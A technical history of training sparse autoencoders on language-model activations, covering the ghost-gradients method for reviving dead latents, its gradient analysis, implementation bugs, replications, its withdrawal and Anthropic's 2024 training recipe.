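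The cancellation also means that a lone dead latent would get the same gradients at a pre-activation of −20 as at −0.9. When several latents are dead, each one's share of the gradient depends on its exponential activation. A latent at −4.9 has an activation 55 times smaller than one at −0.9, so most of the gradient goes to the latents closest to firing.

### Does the extra loss push dead latents upwards?

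Jermyn and Templeton gave an intuition for why the method revives latents. The exponential is positive and has a positive slope, so a dead latent's activation can grow only if its pre-activation rises. Step 3 makes the dead latents' combined output shorter than the residual, so training should tend to lengthen that output by raising the pre-activations.

This reasoning holds if the output and the residual point in the same direction. The calculation below, which is not in their note, shows what happens when they do not.

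Take a single dead latent whose decoder vector $d$ has length one, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $d$ and the residual. Then $u = \frac{1}{2}\lVert r\rVert\, d$, and the part of $r - u$ that lies along $d$ is $\lVert r\rVert(\cos\theta - \frac{1}{2})$. The factor $c$ works out to $1/(\frac{5}{4} - \cos\theta)$. Putting these into the formula for the pre-activation gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z} = -\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\cos\theta - \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{5}{4} - \cos\theta}$$

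Gradient descent raises $z$ only if this is negative, which requires the cosine to exceed one half. Below that, even the shortened output is too long in the direction $d$, so gradient descent shortens it further.

Since $u$ lies along the decoder vector $d$, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $d$ always turns $d$ towards the residual, unless $d$ and the residual are exactly parallel or opposite. The table gives both gradients for the example's residual.

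| Cosine between decoder vector and residual | Factor $c$ | Gradient on the pre-activation | Effect on the pre-activation | Pull turning the decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.57 | +0.14 | falls | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.10 | falls | 0.20 |
| 0.14 (latent C) | 0.90 | +0.08 | falls | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | none | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 2.22 | −0.17 | rises | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.00 | −0.50 | rises | 0 |

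Latent C's decoder vector therefore has to turn toward the residual before C's pre-activation can rise. Suppose that training repeats this one input in tiny steps of plain gradient descent, and that only C changes. The decoder vector starts at 82 degrees from the residual. The pre-activation falls from −0.9 to about −1.3 by the time the angle reaches 60 degrees, then starts to rise. It passes zero, and C fires again, when the angle is down to about 26 degrees, a cosine of 0.9.

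A cosine of one half is high for a real SAE, since a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given residual. The threshold is lower when many latents are dead, because they share the output. For $m$ dead latents with equal pre-activations and perpendicular decoder vectors, each one's pre-activation rises if its cosine exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. For 100 latents the threshold is 0.05, which about one random direction in eight would exceed.

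The formula for a single latent also gives the sum of the gradients on any number of dead pre-activations, if $\theta$ is the angle between the latents' combined output and the residual. So the dead pre-activations rise on average only if the combined output has a cosine above one half with the residual, and the average gradient on each is inversely proportional to the number of dead latents. Senthooran Rajamanoharan noticed this dependence on the number when he differentiated the loss for Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. He found it odd that the last dead latent in a wide SAE should get an update orders of magnitude larger than one that is dead alongside many others. The dependence can be weaker for the decoder vectors. If they are perpendicular and the pre-activations are equal, the gradient on each vector is roughly inversely proportional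 to the square root of the number of dead latents.

A latent needs to fire on only a few inputs, though, so it can revive even if most inputs push its pre-activation down. Suppose that a lone latent's decoder vector matches the residual exactly on 1% of inputs and is perpendicular to it on the others, and that all residuals are equally long. In units of $\lVert r\rVert^2/n$, each matching input pushes the pre-activation up by 2, and each other input pushes it down by 0.4. The encoder bias falls because the sum of these pushes is negative.

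Meanwhile, the encoder vector moves towards the matching inputs, which raises the pre-activation on those inputs in proportion to the square of their centred length. If the other inputs are unrelated to the matching ones, the latent's pre-activation on the matching inputs rises overall once that length exceeds about 4.3. Activations are often longer than this. SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, can rescale them to an average length equal to the square root of their number of entries, which is 22.6 for 512 entries.

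A latent needs a falling bias and a sharper encoder vector to become selective, so the method can work well when the latent's decoder vector already points at something the SAE misses. Rajamanoharan wrote that the loss encourages pre-activations to increase "if the feature would be useful", which fits the calculation better than the original intuition does.

Finding that direction is harder. When only one latent is dead, its scaled activation is half the length of the residual, whether or not its encoder vector matches the input. Ghost gradients therefore pull its decoder vector towards an average of the residuals on all inputs, with more weight on badly reconstructed inputs. Resampling sets a latent's direction in one step, whereas ghost gradients adjust it gradually.

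### Details that implementers had to settle

The formulas above assume that the residual is a constant. Jermyn and Templeton say which quantity to hold constant in steps 3 and 5, but not whether gradient may flow back through the residual in step 4. This matters because the residual contains the reconstruction, which the live latents produce.

If gradient flowed through the residual, the extra term would also train the live latents to make their error resemble the dead latents' output. In the example, the main loss pulls the reconstruction equally along both neurons, in the direction (0.5, 0.5). The extra term would add (0.64, 0.20), for a total pull of (1.14, 0.70). The live latents would then be compensating for an output that isn't in the real reconstruction.

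The SAELens code prevents this by detaching the residual, so the backward pass treats it as a constant. Later work on similar losses does the same. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the residual as a frozen target. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), gradient reaches the encoder and decoder weights of the selected dead latents but does not pass through the main reconstruction.

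That paper also points out a less obvious route, through the pre-encoder bias $b_d$. A dead latent's pre-activation depends on $b_d$, so the extra loss trains this bias too, and a change in $b_d$ can alter the pre-activations of every latent, including live ones. Jermyn and Templeton do not mention this route, which an implementer would also have to block to confine ghost gradients to the dead latents.

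Jermyn and Templeton say that the main reconstruction loss is a constant in step 5, but $c$ also contains the error $E$. If gradient flowed through the $E$ in $c$, the product $cE$ would equal the main loss, a constant, and the dead latents would get no gradient. So all of $c$ has to be treated as a constant, which is how Google DeepMind describes it.

They also do not specify whether to calculate $c$ for a whole batch, for each input or for each neuron. SAELens calculates it for each neuron separately. This can change the direction of the update as well as its size, because neurons on which the dead latents' output is already close to the residual get the largest factors. For latent C, the factor is 0.49 on the first neuron and 5.3 on the second, compared with 0.90 on both in the calculation above. If these factors are constants in the backward pass, the gradient on C's pre-activation changes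 from +0.08 to −0.25, so the same input now pushes C up instead of down.

SAELens also averages the extra loss over the neurons but sums the main loss over them. For an activation with 512 entries, this makes the extra loss about 512 times smaller than the main loss instead of equal to it. The difference in size may have had little effect on the dead latents, because Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, and a dead latent's weights get gradients only from the extra loss.

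*A note on ghost grads* warns against adding the decoder's bias $b_d$ to the dead latents' output, a mistake its author had seen in a couple of independent implementations. The main reconstruction already includes $b_d$, so the residual does not. In the example, where $b_d$ is (1, 0), adding it would in effect train the dead latents to predict (−0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

In another mistake, the first code for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* applied the exponential after ReLU instead of replacing ReLU with it. For a dead latent, ReLU outputs zero and has zero slope, so the exponential is always 1 and the encoder gets no gradient.

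The exponential also causes trouble when a supposedly dead latent fires. A latent that counts as dead under the 2-million-token window may still fire strongly now and then. At a pre-activation of 10, ReLU gives 10 and the exponential gives about 22,000. Rajamanoharan found that training occasionally diverged because of such latents, and he fixed it by capping the exponential at 1:

$$e^{\min(z,\,0)}$$

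The cap only affects latents that fire on an input. It holds their activation in the second pass at 1, which removes the gradient on their pre-activation.

### The claims for the method

Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost gradients worked significantly better than resampling. SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, and often none. With equal numbers of live latents, they performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling.

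They gave no figures for either claim and did not say which models they used or how they measured performance. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of live latents is still sensible, because an SAE with more live latents usually reconstructs better. Comparing at equal dictionary size would have mixed up how many latents the method saves with how useful those latents are.

Jermyn and Templeton's claim of few or no dead latents would be strong if they counted dead latents with the same 2-million-token window they used to choose latents for treatment, because most latents in the ultralow density cluster count as dead under that rule. But latents that fire often enough to pass this test may not be interpretable, and Jermyn and Templeton did not report whether they were.

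They estimated that ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation needed to train an SAE, but argued that this was often worthwhile for very large SAEs, where more than half of the latents can die even with resampling.

Ghost gradients double the computation per latent. If half of a large SAE's latents die under resampling, an SAE half that size, trained with ghost gradients and with no dead latents, has as many live latents and takes the same amount of computation to train. If more than half die, matching the number of live latents with ghost gradients takes less computation, and if fewer die, it takes more. Based on computation alone, ghost gradients were therefore attractive only for the largest SAEs.

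Whether ghost gradients double the compute depends on the implementation. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan measured 50% more time per gradient update, because only the decoder had to run twice. His total training time rose by about 25% or less, since loading the data took a comparable amount of time. SAELens runs both the encoder and the decoder twice. With 50% extra compute, the smaller SAE takes less in total once a third of the large one's latents die. AuxK, a related loss that Gao and colleagues introduced later in 2024, adds only about 10%.

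The name "ghost grads" has since been used for other methods, so a favourable result under that name may not apply to the method described here. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* reports that a loss called Ghost Grad prevented a large rise in dead latents and improved the SAE's scores. That loss selects inactive latents more narrowly and has a fixed weight of 1/32, which makes it closer to AuxK.

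The January claims may also not apply to the exact procedure that was published. In the February 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its implementation that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. If the runs behind the claims had this bug, the SAEs that did well were at first trained with ghost gradients on all their latents, including those that were firing normally.

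## January to March 2024: replications, a helpful bug and the withdrawal of ghost gradients

Anthropic had announced ghost gradients without publishing any results, so the first numbers came from outside the company. They looked very good until a reader found a mistake in the code behind them. Over the next two months, Anthropic disclosed a bug of its own and then stopped seeing a benefit from the method, and Google DeepMind found one reason why the original version underperformed.

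### Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders

Joseph Bloom was working on SAEs in a research training programme, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors, when he heard about ghost gradients. About a week later, after his training runs had become much cheaper, he released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for each layer. He trained them on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output (unrelated to the SAE's residual).

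| | Before ghost gradients | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 300 million |
| Resampling events | 3 | none |
| Training time | 20 hours | 3 hours |

Bloom found that the new SAEs were about as sparse as the old ones and reconstructed the activations about as well. He said that each resampling event had made the loss jump, and that he then had to wait for it to settle. Ghost gradients removed the wait, and because few latents died, a smaller dictionary could give similar results.

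Halving the latents and cutting the tokens to 30% reduces the compute for a run by a factor of about 6.7, which matches the drop from 20 hours to 3. The smaller dictionary and fewer tokens therefore account for the whole saving, and ghost gradients contributed only if they made those two cuts possible.

Ghost gradients probably had little to do with the low number of dead latents. Soon after the release, someone pointed out that Bloom's code applied the exponential after ReLU, the mistake described in the previous section. Bloom ran ablations and concluded that the SAEs for the later layers had few dead latents simply because he had made the dictionary smaller. He added that a correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents, but gave no figures.

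So Bloom had trained these SAEs without resampling, and the extra loss he used could not revive a truly dead latent. Even so, 80% to 86% of the latents were alive in the SAEs for the first four layers, 98% in the fifth, and more than 99% in the other seven. Bloom had also raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which Conmy had found to keep latents alive, and initialized the pre-encoder bias to the geometric median of the data, as Bricken and colleagues had done. He had not tested the gradual increase separately from ghost gradients.

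The trend across layers has another possible cause. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer, although activation norms in GPT-2 grow from layer to layer. If the norms triple, the squared error grows ninefold and the L1 penalty only threefold, so the penalty has a third as much weight relative to the error. Georg Lang pointed this out to Bloom, who thought it explained why L0 rose from 12 in the first SAE to 71 in the tenth. A weaker penalty also kills fewer latents, so the later SAEs might have had few dead ones even with a larger dictionary.

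Another reader tested the SAEs on only 8,192 tokens and counted 54% of the latents in the second SAE as alive, compared with Bloom's 83%. Bloom replied that many latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, so a sample that small misses many of them.

### The bug in Anthropic's own code

In the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly of Anthropic disclosed that the company's ghost-gradient code had a bug too. As mentioned in the previous section, it marked every latent as dead for the first K steps of training. Conerly did not give the value of K.

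Conerly's team removed the bug, and the training loss got worse. This loss was the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, without the ghost-gradient term, so the size of that term could not distort the result. But the comparison doesn't show whether the bug left fewer latents dead or made the surviving ones more useful.

Conerly also reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. He was unsure whether they would help there once other settings changed. He wrote that the team did not understand well why and when the method helped, and he expected that better versions existed.

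This weakened the January case for ghost gradients. Jermyn and Templeton had justified the extra computation by its benefit for very large SAEs. Researchers need SAEs of that size mainly for large models, and those were the models on which the gain had mostly disappeared. (Conerly compared sizes of language model, not sizes of SAE, so he did not test the January argument directly.)

### Google DeepMind's replication

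Senthooran Rajamanoharan at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed outside test. The team published it on 19 April 2024, after Anthropic had withdrawn ghost gradients, as one of several short write-ups that the team did not consider ready for a paper.

Rajamanoharan compared four ways of training an SAE: with no treatment for dead latents, with resampling, with the original ghost gradients and with a modified version. He used language models ranging from GELU-1L, which has one layer, to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. He trained the SAEs on three kinds of activation: MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

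For the small models he plotted loss recovered against L0. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, on a scale where replacing them with zeros scores 0%. For deep models he plotted the change in the language model's loss instead. Zeroing one MLP layer in a deep model does little harm, but zeroing the residual stream is disastrous, so the same loss recovered score means different things at different sites.

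In Google DeepMind's runs, the original ghost gradients kept latents alive and beat training with no treatment for dead latents, but at a given L0 they typically recovered less of the loss than resampling did. That conflicts with the January claim that SAEs trained with ghost gradients were at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. If both results are right, the two teams' baselines or settings must have differed in a way that affected the results.

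In a footnote to his write-up, Rajamanoharan describes scaling the dead latents' output to half the length of the input activations, whereas Jermyn and Templeton scaled it to half the length of the residual. In a good SAE the residual is much shorter than the input, so an output half as long as the input would overshoot it. Once the residual is less than half as long as the input, the loss would push the dead pre-activations down, on average, on every input. But Rajamanoharan found that the method kept latents alive, so the footnote is probably worded incorrectly.

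### Why rescaling the loss helps

Rajamanoharan modified the ghost-gradient loss by multiplying it by the fraction of latents that are dead. If 10% are dead, the loss shrinks to a tenth of its size. He meant this to counteract the original loss's dependence on the number of dead latents, which he had found odd.

Write $M$ for the number of latents in the SAE, $m$ for the number that are dead, and $G$ for the sum of the gradients on all the dead pre-activations. For a given angle between the residual and the dead latents' combined output, $G$ does not depend on $m$, as the previous section showed. The average gradient on each dead pre-activation is then

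$$\text{original: } \frac{G}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{rescaled: } \frac{m}{M}\cdot\frac{G}{m} = \frac{G}{M}$$

The rescaled gradient no longer depends on how many latents are dead, but the correction is less exact for the decoder vectors. Under the previous section's assumptions, their original gradients are roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the rescaled ones are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m}/M$. The table shows the original and rescaled gradients for an SAE with 10,000 latents, as multiples of the gradient that a single dead latent gets from the original loss when no others are dead.

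| Dead latents | Pre-activation, original | Pre-activation, rescaled | Decoder vector, original | Decoder vector, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Under the original loss, the last dead latent gets a pre-activation gradient 5,000 times as large as it would get if half the dictionary were dead. Rescaling removes that imbalance but creates a milder one in the decoder vectors, where the last dead latent gets the smallest gradient. Rajamanoharan himself thought there were probably more principled ways to fix the scaling.

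It is less obvious why the size of these gradients should matter, because Adam's scaling largely cancels it for a truly dead latent. But the size can still matter after the latent revives. If the ghost gradients on a weight were 100 times as large as the ordinary ones, Adam's running average of squared gradients would stay high after the revival, and the first ordinary updates would be about 100 times too small. At Adam's usual settings, this effect takes roughly 9,000 steps to fade. A latent that counts as dead but still fires occasionally has the same problem, because large ghost gradients outweigh its gradients from the main loss. Rajamanoharan does not discuss Adam's role, so this explanation is only a possibility.

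### What rescaling says about the bug

Rajamanoharan also tested the effect of Anthropic's bug by treating all latents as dead for the first K steps. He varied K from 0 to 100,000, with 4,096 activation vectors per step. The results improved steadily as K grew with the original loss, but K made little difference with the rescaled loss.

He conjectured that marking every latent as dead helps only because it shrinks the update each dead latent receives. The formulas above are consistent with this. When every latent counts as dead, $m$ equals $M$, so the original loss gives each pre-activation an average gradient of $G/M$, the same as the rescaled loss always gives. If he is right, Anthropic's bug helped because it temporarily weakened a loss that was too strong when few latents were dead.

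Conerly did not say whether the bug was also present in the January runs. If it was, an outside group that implemented the published description correctly would have got worse results than Anthropic, as Google DeepMind's team did.

### How the modified version compared

Rajamanoharan also tried a simpler version that keeps the rescaling by the dead fraction but drops the factor $c$, which scales the extra loss to equal the main reconstruction loss. The results barely changed. He had expected $c$ to steer dead latents towards badly reconstructed inputs, but noted that the extra loss does this without $c$.

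The formula for $c$ in the previous section suggests that it never did much of that. When $c$ is computed for each input, it depends on the angle between the residual and the dead latents' output but not on the residual's length. The factor varies only between 0.44 and 4 and is largest on inputs whose residual the dead latents already predict well.

Both rescaled versions consistently outperformed the original ghost gradients on models up to Pythia-2.8B. They performed about as well as resampling, particularly when between 20 and 100 latents fired per input. In GELU-1L, the rescaled loss came reasonably close to resampling but did not outperform it.

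The ranking also depended on where in the model the SAE was trained. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neurons, and ghost gradients on MLP outputs. This surprised Rajamanoharan, who had expected similar curves at both sites because the output is only a linear transformation of the neurons (plus a constant). He suspected he had not tuned the training settings enough for each site. If so, differences of this size reflect tuning as much as the methods themselves.

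Ghost gradients could also fail when the L1 penalty was very small, whereas resampling reliably converged. Rajamanoharan conjectured that an SAE with almost no sparsity penalty can reconstruct its input nearly perfectly with about 1,000 latents that fire all the time, while the extra loss keeps pushing all the others to fire. He did not consider this serious, since such SAEs are too dense to interpret. He also found that he could turn ghost gradients off part-way through training without much effect, which would reduce the computation they require.

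Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default, though the team thought further improvements to ghost gradients might change its mind. Its own SAEs still had many dead latents. In another part of the same update, Conmy and Nanda reported that most of the 131,072 latents in an SAE they used for GPT-2 XL were dead, but they did not say how they had treated dead latents.

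Rajamanoharan's evidence is better than anything Anthropic published on the question, because it compares the methods side by side on several models. However, he presents the comparisons as curves with hardly any numbers. The curves show which SAEs reconstructed better, but he does not report what share of latents was dead under each method.

### The March withdrawal

In the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan of Anthropic reported that they no longer saw "meaningful improvements" from several of their earlier interventions in SAE training. They had since lowered their training losses through other changes, including bug fixes. They said the earlier interventions had improved the process they used at the time but had now been superseded, and they promised to publish the newer changes after checking them further.

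Anthropic also added banners to the January announcement and Conerly's February update to note that its views on ghost gradients have changed. Another banner in the February issue covers two further interventions, Adam's beta1 setting and pruning (removing parts of a network).

An intervention can help in one training setup and do nothing in another, depending on settings such as Adam's beta1. Beta1 determines how far back Adam's average of past gradients reaches, and so how far a latent drifts after it has died. At a beta1 of 0.99, the leftover steps add up to about 100 times the step the latent took when it last fired, compared with about 9 times at 0.9 and none at 0. A high beta1 can therefore push a dead latent further below the point where it would fire again.

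Google DeepMind also replicated this intervention. Setting beta1 to 0 instead of 0.99 typically improved loss recovered at a given L0, and it never did worse in the team's tests. Removing the pre-encoder bias made the SAE slightly worse with beta1 at 0.99 but made little difference with beta1 at 0. The team knew that Anthropic no longer saw a benefit from setting beta1 to 0, but adopted the setting because of these results.

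The withdrawal of ghost gradients relies on a statement by four researchers who had run the experiments. They published no ablations with it, so nobody outside Anthropic could see how large the benefit had been, which change had removed it, or on which models. The March issue has the same lab-meeting caveat as the January and February issues, so the withdrawal is no weaker as evidence than the announcement, but neither is strong enough to settle a dispute.

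Two explanations fit what the four researchers wrote. The bug fixes may have removed a fault that ghost gradients had been compensating for, in which case the method was never much use in a sound training setup. Or the new setup may have left too few dead latents for any revival method to make much difference, in which case ghost gradients could still help someone whose SAEs lose many latents. Running both the old and the new setup with and without ghost gradients, and counting the dead latents, would have distinguished the two.

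The recipe that Anthropic published a month later in its Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training. This supports the idea that there were few dead latents left to revive. The withdrawal also applies only to Anthropic's own setup. It does not contradict Rajamanoharan's finding that ghost gradients beat training without any treatment for dead latents, which came from SAEs trained differently.

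## April to May 2024: Anthropic's recipe without resampling or ghost gradients

In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly and four colleagues published the training recipe that Anthropic had promised when it withdrew ghost gradients. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of their runs. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported that 65% of latents were dead in the largest SAE they trained with the same recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet.

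### The two recipes side by side

| | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | length fixed at one | any length |
| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ | $\lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ |
| Pre-encoder bias | $b_d$, starting at the geometric median of the data | none; $b_d$ starts at zero and enters only the output |
| Starting weights | PyTorch's default (Kaiming uniform) | random decoder directions with length 0.05 to 1; the encoder is the decoder's transpose |
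| Data scaling | none mentioned | one constant, so that the average input has length $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Penalty warm-up | none mentioned | $\lambda$ rises from 0 over the first 5% of steps |
| Learning rate | lowering it during training brought no gain | falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Gradient clipping | none mentioned | total gradient norm capped at 1 |
| Steps and batch size | 1 million steps of 8,192 | 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 by default |
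| Dead latents | four rounds of resampling | no treatment |

The April SAE computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

The April recipe sums the squared error over the entries of $x$, while the earlier recipe averaged it, so the values of $\lambda$ in the two recipes are not comparable. The default $\lambda$ in April was 5.

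Anthropic considered the combination of the new penalty and free decoder lengths the most important change. When latent $i$ fires, it adds a vector of length $f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$ to the reconstruction, and the penalty now applies to that length. Lengthening the decoder vectors no longer lowers the penalty, so their length doesn't have to be fixed. Dropping the constraint also removes a mismatch between Adam's gradients and the actual changes to the weights, which arose in 2023 because the vectors were reset to length one after each step. Bricken and colleagues got a small gain by removing the part of each gradient that would have changed the length.

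### How the changes could keep latents alive

Anthropic chose these changes because they lowered the loss. It did not ablate every decision and thought that some parts could probably be removed. Anthropic has published no experiment showing which changes keep latents alive, or how, so the mechanisms suggested here are inferred from the loss function and its gradients.

**Decoder length.** Write $u_i$ for the decoder vector scaled to length one. For a latent that fires, the gradients are

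$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lVert d_i\rVert\,(\lambda - 2\,r\cdot u_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = f_i\,(\lambda\,u_i - 2r)$$

If the residual along the latent's direction is smaller than $\lambda/2$, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation, much as it did in the 2023 design. But it now shortens the decoder vector as well, and the shorter that vector gets, the weaker the push on the pre-activation. A latent that is not worth its penalty can therefore fade while it goes on firing. With the length fixed at one, the only way to shrink its contribution is to lower its activation, and that ends in silence. (Adam weakens the effect, because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradient.)

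**Transpose initialisation** starts each latent with its encoder and decoder vectors pointing in the same direction and with a bias of zero. The latent therefore fires only on inputs that have a positive overlap with both vectors. As long as the SAE's first reconstructions are small, the residual is close to the input, so a stronger activation lowers the error on every input that makes the latent fire. If the two directions were independent, about half of those inputs would have a negative overlap with the decoder vector, and training on them would push the latent's activation down.

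The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, but the two can diverge during training. Bricken and colleagues had found that separate encoder vectors help an SAE tell similar features apart, and in Neel Nanda's replication the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5 after training. OpenAI's researchers tested how this initialisation affects dead latents in June 2024.

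**Penalty warm-up.** A new latent has a random direction that explains little of any input, so a full-strength penalty can push its activations down before it has learned anything. Starting at $\lambda = 0$ gives training time to improve that direction by reducing the reconstruction error. The table estimates how much this could matter for an untrained latent, assuming that the residual equals the input and that the inputs' overlaps with any direction follow a standard normal distribution. The data scaling would make the second assumption roughly right if activations varied equally in all directions, but real activations don't.

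| $\lambda$ | Step at which a default run reaches it | Firing inputs that push the latent up, transposed start | The same, independent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 62% | 31% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Without a warm-up, nearly every input that activates such a latent would push its activation down from the first training step. The warm-up delays the full penalty until the SAE has processed about 41 million activation vectors, assuming a batch size of 4,096.

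**No pre-encoder bias.** Removing this bias could lead to more dead latents or fewer, and Anthropic gives no reason for the change. According to the February 2024 note on ultralow-density latents, the bias gives training a second way to silence latents, through neurons that are weakly active on every input. In the earlier example, the encoder received −0.3 from such a neuron, and without the subtraction it receives 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, each update then lowers the pre-activation through that neuron by a ninth as much.

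The encoder now receives the whole average activation. If that average is large, as it can be in the residual stream, a latent whose encoder vector points away from it may be silent on almost every input from the start. Simon and colleagues traced this cause of death in 2026. Drift in $b_d$ can no longer revive such a latent.

Anthropic's stated reason for scaling the data is to make a given $\lambda$ mean the same thing for language models of different sizes. Without scaling, the same $\lambda$ weighs more heavily on smaller activations, as Lang had pointed out in Bloom's SAEs, and may kill more latents. Even with scaling, the same $\lambda$ does not make all SAEs equally sparse. At $\lambda = 5$, Anthropic measured an average L0 of 39 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model and 33 on that model's residual stream.

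Gradient clipping and a falling learning rate should both make it rarer for one oversized update to kill a latent permanently. Clipping stops an unusual batch from dominating Adam's running averages, and the falling learning rate makes late steps smaller. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues saw no gain from lowering the rate during training, but they found that training at a lower rate throughout, given enough steps, produced a lower loss and more real features.

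Neither measure does much about Adam's first few steps. Adam's averages have almost no history at that point, so every weight with a gradient moves by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, which accompanies SAEs trained mostly by the 2023 recipe, describes a short learning-rate warm-up as the fix, because Adam had otherwise killed too many latents at the start. The April recipe has no such warm-up, but its low default learning rate of 0.00005 and the lack of a penalty in the first steps may have a similar effect.

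The shorter run may also help. At a batch size of 4,096, 200,000 steps cover about 819 million activation vectors, a tenth of what Bricken and colleagues used, and they listed too many training steps as one cause of dead latents. But they also listed small batches as a cause, and the April batches are at most half the size of theirs.

### What "under 1% dead" covers

Anthropic's cut-off of 10 million samples is harder for a latent to pass than the one from 2023. A latent that fires at random once in ten million inputs on average has a 37% chance of failing it. So if fewer than 1% of all latents fail, fewer than about 3% can be firing that rarely, whereas 7% of A/1's latents were in the ultralow density cluster. Nearly all latents that fire once in a million inputs would pass, whether or not they mean anything.

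It is less clear which SAEs the figure describes. Anthropic published results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on one-layer and four-layer models, but didn't give the dead share for each run. It also reported increasing the number of latents to "single digit millions without issues" and said that the loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew, on language models of various sizes. With the 2023 setup, large dictionaries had often produced a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. But the loss can fall as dictionaries grow even if many latents are dead. An SAE with 4 million latents, a third of them dead, still has far more working latents than one with 1 million.

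Anthropic left out resampling and ghost gradients because few latents were dead and because neither method had improved the loss. The team generally looked for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at roughly equal loss. If fewer than 1% of latents are dead, reviving all of them adds at most about 1% to the number of working latents, so neither method had much room to help. The result is weak evidence of what they would do for an SAE that loses a third of its latents.

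An unchanged loss is also weak evidence that a few more useful latents would make no difference. In some cases Anthropic had trained an SAE with half as many latents for twice as long, and the squared error and the L1 penalty changed by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%.

Anthropic thought that resampling "low value" latents might still improve the loss. It did not define the term, but latents that fire very rarely, duplicate others or have faded to a tiny contribution would all seem to qualify. The free decoder lengths might even make faded latents more common. None of these latents is dead, so a check for latents that stay silent over a set window would miss them. Choosing which ones to reset would need a measure of how much each one helps.

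The effect of resampling seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a quickly written post from outside Anthropic on SAEs of the older design for Nanda's one-layer model, ranks resampling second in importance, behind only the number of latents. That ranking is a guess from experiments scored on L0 and loss recovered. Still, resampling seemed nearly indispensable under the older recipe but made no measurable difference under Anthropic's new one.

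### The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, all with $\lambda = 5$. They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, the same cut-off as in April.

| Latents | Dead share | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 21,000 | about 1.0 million |
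| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 1.5 million | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 21.8 million | about 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, while the number of live latents grew about 11-fold. The SAE with 1 million latents comes close to the April figure. In the SAE with 4 million latents, more than a third were dead, although Anthropic had reported a month earlier that SAEs in this size range had no issues.

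Templeton and colleagues do not explain these shares. They write only that they expect improvements to the training procedure may reduce the number of dead latents. Other parts of their paper make some explanations more likely than others.

The language model can't be the whole cause. Claude 3 Sonnet is much larger than the one-layer and four-layer models in the April results, but all three SAEs were trained on the same layer of it, and the smallest had few dead latents. The SAEs differed in dictionary size and in whatever changed along with it, such as the number of training steps and the learning rate.

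The largest SAE had nearly 22 million dead latents, yet many known concepts had no latent of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in this SAE. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model. The dead latents therefore didn't mean that the SAE had run out of things to represent, as they would have in Conjecture's early work.

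### Rare concepts and too little data

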